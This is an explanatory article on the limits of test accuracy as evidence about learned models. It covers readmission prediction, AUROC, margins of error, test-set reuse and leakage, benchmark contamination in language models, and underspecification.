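# What test accuracy does and does not establish about a learned model

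## What is test accuracy, and which further claims are made on the strength of it?

Test accuracy is the share of examples that a learned model gets right on data its developers kept out of training. A learned model is a program, such as a spam filter, image classifier, medical risk score or language model, that gets its behaviour from fitting recorded examples rather than from hand-written rules. Such models usually come with a test score, which is often the main reason people give for trusting them. The score estimates only how often the model will be right, on average, on more data of the same kind, but people infer much more from it.

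### A hospital and its readmissions

Suppose a hospital wants to predict which patients will return within 90 days of discharge, and has records of 10,000 past discharges. Each record contains *features*, which are facts known on the day of discharge, such as age, length of stay and number of earlier admissions. It also shows whether the patient returned within 90 days. This is the *prediction target*, and its recorded value for one patient is the *label*.

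The developers shuffle the records and divide them into three sets. The learning procedure uses the *training set* of 6,000 records to adjust the model's internal numbers so that a *loss* becomes small. A loss is a rule that assigns a penalty to a prediction by comparing it with the label; the simplest assigns 1 to a wrong answer and 0 to a right one. The developers use the *validation set* of 2,000 records to choose between candidate models and settings. They don't use the last 2,000 records, the *held-out test set*, until they have one finished model to score. They need this third set because the candidate that scores best on any one set of data does so partly by luck, so its score on that set overstates how good it is.

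Suppose the finished model gives every patient a probability of return, and the hospital flags everyone above some threshold. The results on the test set look like this:

| | Came back | Did not come back |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 50 | 110 |
| Not flagged | 250 | 1,590 |

The model is right about 50 + 1,590 = 1,640 patients, so its test accuracy is 82%. A rule that flags nobody is right about 1,700 of them, or 85%. Judged by accuracy, the hospital would do better without the model, even though a patient it flags is about twice as likely to return as the average patient (31% against 15%). The same problem occurs with real patients. *Predictive Analysis of Social Determinants of Health in Posterior Cervical Spine Surgery* includes a baseline that never predicts readmission. About 15% of the patients came back, so the baseline is right about 85% of the time but finds none of them. In *Performance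 evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) call accuracy an "improper" measure at most clinically relevant thresholds, meaning that a model with the correct probabilities need not get the best expected score.

For this reason medical work mostly reports a different number, the AUROC. This is the chance that the model gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen patient who came back than to a randomly chosen patient who did not. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUROC of 1. The test set above contains 300 × 1,700 = 510,000 such pairs, so a model that orders 331,500 of them correctly has an AUROC of 0.65. Real readmission models have about the same AUROC. *Machine Learning Prediction of 90-Day Readmission and Mortality in General Internal Medicine* reports 0.645 for its best model and puts the usual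 range in systematic reviews at 0.60 to 0.70.

The initials stand for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the share of returning patients the model flags against the share of non-returning patients it flags, as the threshold moves from strict to lax. *The meaning and use of the area under a receiver operating characteristic* (1982) showed that the area under this curve equals the chance of ordering a random pair correctly.

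The AUROC depends only on the order of the probabilities. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every probability from an ovarian-cancer model by 100 would make even a woman at extreme risk seem safe, but would leave the AUROC unchanged. *Calibration*, the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, therefore needs a separate check. Curves with the same area can also have different shapes. Hardt and Recht (2021), in the machine-learning textbook *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, draw two curves with equal areas. If the false-alarm rate has to stay below 10%, one curve allows a detection rate of 80% and the other only 50%.

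*Validation of 30-Day Pediatric Hospital Readmission Risk Prediction Models* repeats a common scale for grading AUROC values, on which 0.7 to 0.8 is acceptable and 0.8 to 0.9 is excellent. Van Calster and colleagues recommend always reporting the AUROC but reject this grading because no AUROC value makes a model useful.

### From the test set to the population

Nobody cares about those 2,000 patients as such, since the hospital already knows what happened to them. They stand in for a population. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, a philosophical study of what test scores can support, write the two quantities involved as follows. The *empirical error* of a model $f$ is its average loss on the test set:

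$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{|D_e|} \sum_{(x_i, y_i) \in D_e} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

Here $D_e$ is the test set and $|D_e|$ the number of examples in it, $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the features and the label of example $i$, and $\ell$ is the loss. With a penalty of 1 per mistake, the readmission model's empirical error is 360/2,000 = 0.18, which is one minus its accuracy. The *expected error* is the average loss over the whole population:

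$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{X,Y}[\ell(f(X), Y)]$$

$X$ and $Y$ are the features and label of a random draw from the fixed, unknown distribution that supplied the test set. People want to know the probability that the model predicts $Y$ correctly from $X$. They estimate it with test accuracy, which anyone can compute.

The condition that the population be "the same one that supplied the test set" is important. For the invented hospital, that population is patients like those it discharged in the years on file, treated and recorded as they were then. Next year's patients belong to it only if nothing relevant changes.

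### Where held-out testing came from

The practice began with handwriting. In 1959 Bill Highleyman and Louis Kamentsky, at Bell Labs, designed a scanner and used it to collect the capital letters and the ten digits from 50 writers, 1,800 characters in all, on punch cards. As Hardt and Recht tell it, the two men published an analysis saying that they could not reproduce the results of a recognition method by Woody Bledsoe. Bledsoe thought their numbers too low and asked for the data, and Highleyman mailed him the cards. Bledsoe then used 40 writers for training and the other ten for testing, which may be the first train-test split anyone made. His error was about 60%. Chao Kong Chow, with the same split and another method, got it down to 41.7%. (Bledsoe's split was stricter than a random shuffle of characters, since it tested the method on hands it had never met.)

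Highleyman also wrote the first formal study of the subject. *The Design and Analysis of Pattern Recognition Experiments* (1962) treats designing a recognition machine and testing it as separate processes. It gives confidence intervals for test results and concludes that the test portion of the data should never be smaller than the design portion. Few have followed that advice, and MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits since 1998, has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images in its usual form.

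Fewer than twenty copies of Highleyman's data may have existed, and the idea received little attention until the late 1980s, when the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) took it up. DARPA had paid for a good deal of artificial intelligence research that delivered less than promised, so Charles Wayne, who ran its speech-recognition programme, had a government standards institute build shared speech datasets and graded projects by their performance on them. TIMIT, an early product of the programme, appeared as a prototype on CD-ROM in December 1988, with ten sentences from each of 630 speakers and a training/test split. Hardt and Recht quote a later verdict that the arrangement made the project "glamour-and-deceit-proof". Researchers had objected to two tests a year, but they were soon testing themselves every hour.

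The *common task framework* combined a concrete problem, public training data, and scoring on data the competitors had not seen. Its modest purpose was to let a funder see whether one system did better than another on a fixed problem. Freiesleben and Zezulka observe that researchers across the sciences now use such scores to justify claims the tests were never designed to support.

### What people take a good score to show

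Suppose the hospital's model had an AUROC of 0.85, much better than its actual score, and a manager had to decide whether to buy it. She would probably believe several things about the model beyond its expected error.

The hospital cares about which patients get worse after going home, and she will probably assume that the model predicts this. But the records show only returns to this hospital, so a patient who dies at home or goes to a different hospital counts as a success. Getting worse is called the *construct*, and readmission is a *proxy* for it. A real American algorithm had a similar gap because it predicted health costs instead of health need. A test score cannot reveal such a gap, because the test labels have it too. Anglin (2025), in *Addressing Threats to Validity in Supervised Machine Learning*, describes the same problem with software that grades essays. Human raters first turn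 "writing quality" into marks, then a model imitates the marks, and something can be lost at either step.

She will also expect next year's patients to resemble last year's. A random split can't test that expectation, because the test patients come from the same years and wards as the training patients. Biecek and Samek (2025), in *Model Science*, call such test data "optimistic". They rank testing on it above testing on the training data, but below testing on a later period or another region. Tests in which someone tries to make the model fail rank higher still.

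The model still produces a probability for a patient unlike any in the records, such as a newborn when the training data contain only adults. Test accuracy doesn't show whether the model would flag such a case, though the manager may suppose that a model this good would. A test set from the same adult records contains no newborns, and plain accuracy gives no credit for *abstention*, or declining to answer.

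Finally, the software may come with explanations, for instance that "three earlier admissions" was the main reason for a patient's high risk. Accuracy measures only how often the model is right, not how it reaches its answers. Biecek and Samek recall an image classifier that seemed good at telling wolves from huskies but relied on the snow in the background.

### Score plus assumptions

Educational testing has dealt with this kind of overreach for a long time, because an exam mark, too, invites conclusions well beyond the exam. Kane, in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013), proposed treating each such conclusion as an argument. Whoever draws it should write out the steps from the score to the claim, along with the assumptions each step needs, and then ask how plausible those assumptions are. Freiesleben and Zezulka adapt this *argument-based* account to machine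 learning and compress it into one line:

$$M(F) \wedge A \rightarrow I$$

$M(F)$ is the measured performance of a set of models $F$, $A$ is a set of assumptions, or *validity conditions*, and $I$ is the inference. The procedure is to state the intended conclusion exactly, list the conditions under which it would follow, collect evidence for and against each condition, and cut the conclusion back to what the evidence supports. The listed conditions are sufficient but not always necessary, so a weaker one is sometimes enough. Still, a single failed condition can undermine the conclusion even if the others hold.

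They distinguish five inferences, each of which can be put in terms of the hospital.

- *Generalization* goes from the error on the test set to the expected error in the population behind it. It holds if the test data are independent of the model, are independent draws from one distribution, and are numerous enough.
- *Extrapolation* goes from one test to other relevant tests, say from this hospital's records to another's. Scores have to stay similar across related problems and populations, and a score on one metric has to be informative about the others. (On ImageNet, a famous image-classification test, the ranking of models carries over to new data much better than their accuracies do.)
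- *Conceptualization* goes from tests to the task people have in mind, such as spotting patients who will get worse. The target must capture that task, the data must represent the relevant cases, and the metric must reflect what it means to do the task well.
- *Predictability* goes from the lowest error anyone has reached to the lowest error possible. It requires a varied set of models, plenty of data, and measurements of the features that matter.
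- *Decision* goes from performance to use. The decision rule has to reflect the costs and benefits, treat subgroups fairly, and have no bad effects on the wider system.

The predictability inference, which takes low accuracy as evidence that an outcome is unpredictable, is the least familiar of these. In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, 160 teams used a long-running survey of more than 4,200 families to predict how 15-year-olds were faring. On a scale where 0 is no better than guessing the average and 1 is perfect, the best models reached 0.23 for material hardship and 0.19 for school grades. Limits in the data may explain these low scores, so they don't establish that life outcomes are unpredictable. The survey had 12,942 features, a great many for so few families, and interviewers who later visited 40 of the families found causes it had never recorded, such as one girl's strong circle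 of support outside her immediate family. Freiesleben and Zezulka draw the narrower conclusion that prediction from the data typically available is very likely to be poor.

For decisions, the missing ingredient is what each kind of mistake costs. Manski (2026), in *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*, complains that the usual ways of evaluating predictions are remote from patient care. Take a doctor choosing between watching a patient and treating aggressively, where treatment changes how bad the illness is but not who gets it. In Manski's analysis she should treat when the probability of illness exceeds

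$$P^* = \frac{\text{harm of treating a healthy patient}}{\text{harm of treating a healthy patient} + \text{benefit of treating an ill one}}$$

If the benefit is nine times the harm, the threshold is 10%. Van Calster and colleagues say this threshold is often recommended for deciding on advanced surgery for ovarian tumours, though clinicians they cite would accept anything from 5% to 40%. The AUROC does not include harm or benefit. Van Calster and colleagues therefore argue that good discrimination and calibration are not enough to show that a model can aid decisions.

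Two of the manager's four beliefs fit this scheme. Her belief that the model predicts the right thing is a conceptualization inference, and her belief that it will still work next year is mostly extrapolation. The other two, about unfamiliar patients and about explanations, match none of the five inferences, which all concern how well a model predicts or what to do with its predictions. One can still write them as "score plus assumptions", but the assumptions then provide nearly all the support.

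Anglin grants that the argument-based approach is more comprehensive but finds it hard to carry out in full, and instead offers researchers a checklist based on construct, statistical, external and internal validity.

A deeper disagreement is whether validity belongs to a test or to an interpretation of its results. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, in *The concept of validity*, hold that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the results. On Kane's account, validity belongs to the interpretation, so the same readmission score can be valid as an estimate of expected error but invalid as grounds for deciding who gets a nurse's visit. Freiesleben and Zezulka regard the two views as complementary because the first concerns what validity is and the second concerns how we can know that it holds. They work with the second,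 which is also more useful to a manager who wants to draw several conclusions from a single score.

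## What does a high score on held-out data prove?

A high score on held-out data proves that the model's expected error is low, within a margin that can be calculated, if three conditions hold. The test data must not have influenced how the developers built or chose the model, the examples must be independent draws from one population, and there must be enough of them. This is true for any model, from a rule of thumb to a neural network with billions of parameters, even if nobody understands how it gets its answers.

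### The margin of error

Suppose a finished model has expected error $R$. On one randomly drawn test example its loss is 1 with probability $R$ and 0 otherwise, and the empirical error $\hat{R}$ is the average of $n$ such losses. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits how often an average of independent numbers between 0 and 1 can land far from its expected value. For any distance $\epsilon$,

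$$P(|\hat{R} - R| \geq \epsilon) \leq 2e^{-2n\epsilon^2}$$

To get a margin that fails for at most 5% of the test sets one might draw, set the right-hand side equal to $\delta = 0.05$ and solve for $\epsilon$:

$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With 10,000 test examples this comes to $\sqrt{3.69/20{,}000} \approx 0.0136$, or about 1.4 percentage points either way. The invented hospital has 2,000 test records, which gives 3.0 points, so its measured accuracy of 82% is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 79% to 85%. The margin doesn't depend on the size of the population, and halving it takes four times as many test examples because $n$ is under a square root.

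Developers usually score more than one model. With $k$ models, the chance that at least one score is off by $\epsilon$ or more is at most $k$ times the chance for a single model (the *union bound*), so $2/\delta$ in the formula becomes $2k/\delta$. With 10,000 examples, the margin is about 2.3 points for 1,000 models and only 3.0 for a million. This calculation requires the developers to have fixed all the models before they saw any of the scores.

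Comparing two models on the same examples is more precise than these separate margins suggest. The hospital's model scored 82% and the rule that flags nobody scored 85%, a gap no larger than the 3 points of uncertainty on each score. But the two differ only on the 160 patients the model flagged, and the rule was right for 110 of them and the model for 50. If they were equally accurate, a split this lopsided would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 tests.

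If a model makes no mistakes on a test, we can bound its error rate more tightly. If the expected error is $R$, the chance of getting all $n$ examples right is $(1-R)^n$, which drops below 5% once $R$ exceeds roughly $3/n$. This is the *rule of three*. It gives an upper bound of about 0.03% for a perfect score on 10,000 examples and 3% for a perfect score on 100. Showing by testing alone that a model fails less than once in a million cases takes about three million cases without a failure.

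### Reusing a test set

People usually score a model, change it in response and score it again, rather than fixing all their models in advance. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) explains that once a team on a public leaderboard changes its model in response to a held-out score, the model depends on the held-out data, and its public score can keep improving while its real performance does not.

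Hardt and Recht show how to overfit a test set on purpose. They generate models that answer a yes-or-no question by coin flip, score them all on the test set, discard those at or below 50%, and let the rest vote. With 1,000 models and 10,000 test examples, the 500 or so survivors average about 50.4%, purely by luck. Voting combines their small advantages, so the majority answer scores about 57% on the test set, but it is right only half the time on fresh data.

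With this recipe, the gap between test accuracy and true accuracy grows like $\sqrt{k/n}$. For models fixed in advance, the margin grows only like $\sqrt{\log k / n}$. Going from 100 models to 10,000 multiplies the gap by 10 and the margin by 1.4. Hardt and Recht also prove that no strategy produces a much larger gap than the coin-flip recipe, but a gap growing at that rate would quickly make a popular test set useless.

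By the mid-2010s, researchers had been tuning models against the same ImageNet pictures for years. To see how much this had inflated accuracy, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They collected new photographs from Flickr, the original source, uploaded at about the same time as the old ones, and paid online workers to check the labels under the original instructions. When they scored a decade's worth of models on 10,000 of the new images, accuracy fell by about 11 to 14 points, but the order of the models hardly changed. The best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, which set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%.

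Three things could produce such a drop, and Recht and colleagues separate them by writing the difference between the old and new test errors as a sum:

$$\hat{R}_{\text{old}} - \hat{R}_{\text{new}} = (\hat{R}_{\text{old}} - R_{\text{old}}) + (R_{\text{old}} - R_{\text{new}}) + (\hat{R}_{\text{new}} - R_{\text{new}})(-1)$$

The last term is the luck of the draw in the new test set, which accounts for about one point at most. The first is the effect of tuning against the old test set. If tuning were to blame, the later models, which had more chance to adapt to the old images, should have lost more. They lost slightly less: each point gained on the old ImageNet test was worth about 1.1 points on the new one, and on CIFAR-10, a smaller image test that the team also rebuilt, about 1.7. (Tuning that cost every model the same number of points would escape this check, as Recht and colleagues acknowledge.)

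That leaves the middle term, a difference between the two populations of images. The team had matched the old and new images on *selection frequency*, the share of workers who agreed that an image matched its label. When they chose the new images that workers accepted most often, the models scored about 2 points higher than on the original test. So accuracy varied by 14 points depending on which correctly labelled images from one website the team chose.

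Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found that the old and new picture sets had been matched incorrectly. Recht's team had estimated selection frequencies from about ten workers per picture, so some of the new pictures scored high by luck. Engstrom and colleagues compare this to flipping a mix of fair and two-headed coins ten times each. A few fair coins will land heads every time and look two-headed, but more flips would turn up tails. When Engstrom and colleagues showed each picture to 40 workers, the average selection frequency was 85.2% for the old set and 80.7% for the new one. After they corrected for this bias, only 3.6 points (give or take 1.5) of the original 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained.

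The episode mostly shows that a test score describes accuracy on a particular population of data. Years of reusing the test set did little visible harm to the ranking of models, but 82.9% was the accuracy on pictures filtered in one particular way, and a careful team following the published instructions could not produce more of them.

Reuse did so little harm partly because real models resemble one another. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs and found that two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images on average. Models of the same accuracy that made their mistakes independently would match on 62%. The union bound adds up each model's chance of a misleading score as if those chances never overlapped. When models make the same mistakes, a test set that overstates one model's accuracy tends to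 overstate the others' too, so the chance that some score is badly off rises much less than the bound assumes. With 50,000 images, the ordinary bound guarantees at 95% confidence that the scores of 257,397 models fixed in advance will all be within one percentage point of their true accuracy. Taking similarity into account raises that number about fourfold.

Publication habits may also help, because researchers mostly report a model only when it clearly beats the previous best, so most scores never influence anyone else's work. The *Ladder algorithm*, which Hardt and Recht describe, applies this habit to leaderboards. It posts a new score only if that score beats the best so far by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old best. Competitors then learn much less about the test set from each submission.

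The same pattern holds beyond images. Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) studied more than a hundred competitions on the platform Kaggle, where entrants check their progress against one held-out set as often as the rules allow, and a second set, used once, decides the winner. They compared the two rankings and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Reusing a held-out set can in theory cause severe overfitting, but people who are trying to build good models don't seem to come near that worst case.

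### Leakage

A faulty split distorts a test score more than reusing the test set does, and it can do so the first time the set is used. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, define *leakage* as a relationship between the features and the target that exists only because of how the data was collected, sampled or prepared. This relationship raises the test score but is absent when the model is used on real cases.

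Some forms of data leakage are crude, such as having no separate test set, but others are easy to miss. If researchers copy their few examples of a rare disease to balance the data before splitting it, copies of the same patient's data end up in both the training and test sets. If they select features using all the data, the test labels influence the model. One study predicted high blood pressure from features that included drugs for high blood pressure. Another, on diagnosing autism, left out the borderline cases, which are hard to diagnose.

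In 2023 Kapoor and Narayanan counted 294 papers affected by leakage, across 17 fields. Their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had reached 648 papers in 30 fields at its latest count, in May 2024. They collected reviews that had already found errors, so these counts don't show how common leakage is. Within those reviews, the share of affected papers ranges from 18 of 122 in one on neuroimaging to all 17 in one on satellite imaging. In AI Snake Oil's *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, they call the total a "vast underestimate" because researchers in most fields have never looked for leakage systematically.

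Kapoor and Narayanan's own case study is about predicting civil wars. Papers in leading political science journals had reported that complex machine-learning models far outperform logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. One team had filled in missing values for the training and test data together, two later papers reused the resulting dataset, and a fourth paper used features that were proxies for the outcome. When Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did not perform substantively better than logistic regression. Readers could not have caught these errors from the papers alone, so Kapoor and Narayanan propose that researchers answer 21 questions about their data and argue explicitly that each kind of leakage is absent.

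### Contamination in language models

Language models learn from text across the internet, which includes published tests, their answers and discussions of both. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) distinguishes three degrees of such *contamination*: exact copies of test questions in the training data, rewordings with the same meaning, and other questions from the same source as the test. Only copies and rewordings make the test no longer independent of the model. Every ordinary train-test split trains the model on other questions from the same source, and the score still estimates expected error on questions of that kind. However, it is weaker evidence of how the model would do on anything else.

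Filtering out exact matches before training is not enough to keep test questions out of the training data. According to *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), they can enter through scraped copies of the test files, blog posts and worked solutions, fine-tuning data that imitate the test, and deliberate inclusion by developers who want a better ranking.

SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs from public software projects that models must fix, was for a time the standard measure of coding ability. According to *Cross-Context Verification* (2026), Liang and colleagues found in 2025 that models could recall which file to change in up to 76% of the benchmark's problems, compared with at most 53% for projects outside it. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) reports a stricter check, in which models got a problem's identifier and a few fragments of its description but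 had no access to the code. Every model showed clear signs of leakage on more than 65% of the problems and could recall parts of the actual fix or the hidden tests on more than 18%.

*SWE Atlas* (2026) notes that OpenAI has stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and that Anthropic now leaves out problems that show signs of memorization. Some of the benchmark's tests also rejected correct solutions. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of problems that models often failed, in which at least 59.4% had such tests. Memorization can therefore raise a model's score while faulty tests lower it, and the average doesn't show either effect.

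The most direct evidence of leaked test questions comes from *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), which covers four *base models*, language models not yet trained to follow instructions. The experimenters gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, and let it keep writing after its answer. Some models then produced the test's next questions in order, with the correct answers. A question counted as leaked only if the model reproduced all of it and its reference answer exactly, apart from spacing and capital letters. By this standard, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, including the original's misspelling "examble" in one solution. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9%.

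The experimenters then recalculated every model's average over 20 tests, marking all leaked questions wrong. ERNIE fell from 85.2 to 68.6 and from first place to last, while DeepSeek lost 1.5 points. The corrected scores don't estimate expected error either. They can be too low, because a model may be able to solve a leaked problem without having seen it. ERNIE drops from 91% to 17% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, and it could surely solve some of the leaked problems there. They can also be too high, because the strict matching rule misses any question the model has learned in different words.

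Rewriting the test is another way to look for contamination, but the results are harder to interpret. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also repeats an experiment in which Lo and Lo changed the requirements or starting code of 89 familiar programming tasks. Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 84% of the original tasks and 68% of the altered ones. Memorization may explain the drop, but the altered tasks may also be harder, and the ImageNet case showed that a drop on a rebuilt test can have more than one cause. Recitation of the hidden test is stronger evidence of contamination.

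Failing to find recitation proves less than finding it. *SWE Atlas* compared models' successful solutions to its own newer tasks with the official solutions, found them quite different, and concluded that the models were not copying. It adds that this does not rule out contamination.

### Examples that depend on one another

The margin of 1.4 points was calculated for 10,000 independent examples. Suppose the test set instead contains 20 scans from each of 500 patients. If a model misreads one scan of an unusual lung, it will probably misread that patient's other 19. Hoeffding's inequality still applies to the patients' average errors if the patients are independent, but with $n = 500$ the margin is 6.1 points.

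A high score is weaker evidence if scans of the same patient are in both the training and the test set, because the model can then do well by recognising the patient. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a tissue-analysis study with this flaw, which claimed to predict gene mutations in new patients but tested the model on patients from the training set. The invented hospital made a similar mistake by shuffling discharges instead of patients, so a patient discharged three times may appear in both sets. Whether this matters depends on the claim. If the hospital wants to know how the model does on people it has never treated, it should keep all of a patient's records on the same side of the split.

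Collecting more test data doesn't correct a misleading error estimate if the data keep coming from the same unrepresentative places. Meteorologists predict the temperature of the sea surface at every point on a grid, but they can check the predictions only where there are boats and buoys. Suppose a model's error rate is 5% near the coast and 25% in the open sea. If 90% of the buoys are near the coast, the average error at the buoys is 7%. If 80% of the grid is open sea, the average error on the grid is 21%. Adding more buoys in the same proportions makes the 7% estimate more precise but doesn't bring it closer to 21%.

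Burt, Shen and Broderick (2024), in *Consistent Validation for Predictive Methods in Spatial Settings*, prove that the average error on held-out data can misjudge a model's error at the places where people want predictions, even when the test locations become so dense that there is one arbitrarily close to every such place. The average doesn't depend on where those places are, so it can't be right for every set of them. A common remedy is to choose test locations far from the training locations, but in simulations this can also misjudge the error.

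Burt and colleagues instead estimate the error at each place of interest from the nearest checked locations. Using only one location makes the estimate noisy, and using too many includes places where the model behaves differently, so they choose the number based on the positions of the points. They prove that the estimate then approaches the true average error as observations fill the region. The proof requires that the model's average error change gradually from place to place, and it doesn't cover regions far from any observation.

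Nobody can verify independence by inspecting a finished dataset. Freiesleben and Zezulka treat independence as a guideline for collecting data, and would also accept a test set randomly sampled from a fixed population.

### What an average hides

All three conditions can hold and the score can still mislead someone who cares about a particular group. Take a test set of 10,000 patients, 500 of whom belong to a minority:

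| | Patients | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 9,500 | 9,215 | 97% |
| Minority | 500 | 285 | 57% |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 9,500 | 95% |

If a minority group makes up 5% of the test set, a model that is right about 95% of each group gets the same overall score as one that is right about everyone in the majority and wrong about everyone in the minority.

A group's error rate cannot exceed the overall error rate divided by the group's share of the population. If the overall error rate is 5%, a group that makes up half the population has an error rate of at most 10%, but a group that makes up 5% of it could have an error rate of 100%.

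The remedy is to score each group separately, but the margin of error then depends on the number of patients in that group. The minority's 57%, measured on 500 patients, has a margin of error of 6.1 points. With 50 patients, it would be 19 points. Checking 20 groups of 500 at once, with 95% confidence in all the results together, requires a margin of 8.2 points for each. A test set large enough to estimate average accuracy may therefore be far too small to estimate accuracy for a small group. Hardt and Recht describe Buolamwini and Gebru's finding that two standard collections of faces consisted overwhelmingly of lighter-skinned people. On a balanced collection that Buolamwini and Gebru assembled, commercial face-analysis software made the most mistakes on darker-skinned women.

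Separate accuracies have their own trap. Hardt and Recht report that a simple model trained on US census records from 1994 predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 with 85% accuracy overall, 91% for Black people and nearly 93% for women. Almost everyone in the latter two groups earned less than that, so a model could score well on them by always answering "no". (In this case the AUROC was higher for these groups as well, which is unusual.)

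### What a low score proves

A low score has the same margin of error as a high one, and under the same conditions it proves that this model's expected error is high. Showing that the outcome itself is unpredictable takes much more evidence. The Fragile Families Challenge is a good case for judging how much more, because its organisers did most things right. The answers for its six outcomes came from a survey round that was not yet public, so nobody could have tuned a model to them.

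The best scores among the 160 submissions were 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for school grades and only 0.03 for whether a parent had lost a job. A score of 0.23 means that the model's squared errors add up to 23% less than those from guessing the average for every family. The ranking was unstable. When the organisers resampled the test data, a different model came first for grades more than half the time. This hardly matters here, since every model did badly.

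We can conclude that nobody could do better only after comparing these models with the *Bayes-optimal* model, which makes the best predictions the features allow. Freiesleben and Zezulka ask for varied submissions and plenty of data so that the best submissions come close to that model. Even the Bayes-optimal model can do badly if the survey left out features or measured the target poorly, so we also have to rule out these problems.

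The submissions covered the methods then available, but there may have been too little data, with about three features for every family and only some of the families available for training. The later interviews with families revealed causes the survey hadn't recorded, answers that were too coarse or wrong, and events that happened only after the survey. A better survey could record the missing causes and make the answers more precise. Only the later events suggest that the outcomes are really unpredictable, and even their effect depends on how far ahead one tries to predict.

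Other results also give reason not to generalize about how predictable lives are. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite a 2025 study by Zheng and Cheng, who predicted hourly wages for Americans in their forties with a score of 0.53 on the same scale but had little success with total income or employment. The Fragile Families survey focused on children of unmarried parents in large cities, whose families were poorer than average, and measured them at 15, when lives change quickly.

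A single good score on a clean test shows that an outcome can be predicted at least that well from those features, but even 160 low scores don't rule out that another model or a better survey would succeed.

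## Can models with the same test score have learned different things?

Two models can make identical predictions on a test set while relying on different features. Their predictions differ once those features stop occurring together. Developers can't tell from the test score which of the two models they have, and more test data from the same population doesn't help, because the models agree on all of it.

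### Two features that always agree

Suppose the invented hospital charges 1,000 dollars a night. Its records list the number of nights each patient stayed, $x_1$, and the patient's bill in thousands of dollars, $x_2$, so the two numbers are equal for everyone on file. Suppose also that each night in hospital goes with two more percentage points of readmission risk. Then every model of the form

$$\text{risk in \%} = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2, \qquad w_1 + w_2 = 2$$

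gives each patient on file the correct risk. All these models have the same accuracy, the same AUROC and the same calibration on any test set from these records. Next year the hospital raises its price to 1,500 dollars a night, and a patient stays for ten nights:

| Model | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | Risk at the old price | Risk at the new price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nights only | 2 | 0 | 20% | 20% |
| Bill only | 0 | 2 | 20% | 30% |
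| Average of the two | 1 | 1 | 20% | 25% |

The price doesn't affect anyone's health, so the nights-only model is still right, but the old records give no reason to prefer it. Even a million patients at the old price would not show whether ten-night patients at the new price have a 20% or a 30% risk, but a few hundred of those patients would.

The trained model depends on the starting weights. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, repeatedly changes each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. Since $x_1$ and $x_2$ are equal, both weights always change by the same amount, so $w_1 - w_2$ never changes. Starting from (0, 0) leads to the average model, while starting from (1, 0) leads to (1.5, 0.5), which gives the same patient a risk of 22.5% at the new price. Developers usually draw the starting weights at random, so the *random seed*, a number that fixes a program's random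 choices, determines which model they get.

The bill in this example is a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the target in the available data but not where the model will be used. If the price never changed, relying on the bill would do no harm. *Underspecification* is the wider situation in which many different models fit the data and score equally well on the test set. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) applies the term to a whole training procedure. If the procedure could return many models with nearly the lowest expected error, and developers check only that error, they get an arbitrary one of those models.

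An epidemic gives a less artificial example. In the early weeks nearly everyone can still catch the disease, and infections grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ is the number of people an infected person infects per day and $D$ is the number of days they stay infectious. We can therefore estimate only this difference from early case counts. Growth of about 10% a day fits $\beta = 0.2$ with $D = 10$ and $\beta = 0.6$ with $D = 2$ equally well, but in the standard epidemic model about 15% of the population is ill at the peak in the first case and about 1.5% in the second. D'Amour and colleagues fitted this model to simulated early data and got peaks that differed by orders of magnitude, depending on the starting value of $D$.

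Real models with equal scores also make different predictions for individual cases in the test population, which statisticians call *predictive multiplicity*. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) gives the example of two equally accurate lending models, one of which would approve an applicant whom the other would refuse. If the bank uses the model that refuses the applicant, the applicant has reason to ask why it uses that model instead of the other.

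### Training the same model again

D'Amour and colleagues looked for underspecification in ordinary deep-learning models by training the same model several times, changing only the random seed. They checked that the copies did about equally well on the usual test set, then compared them on *stress tests*, which measure behaviour that the usual test leaves out.

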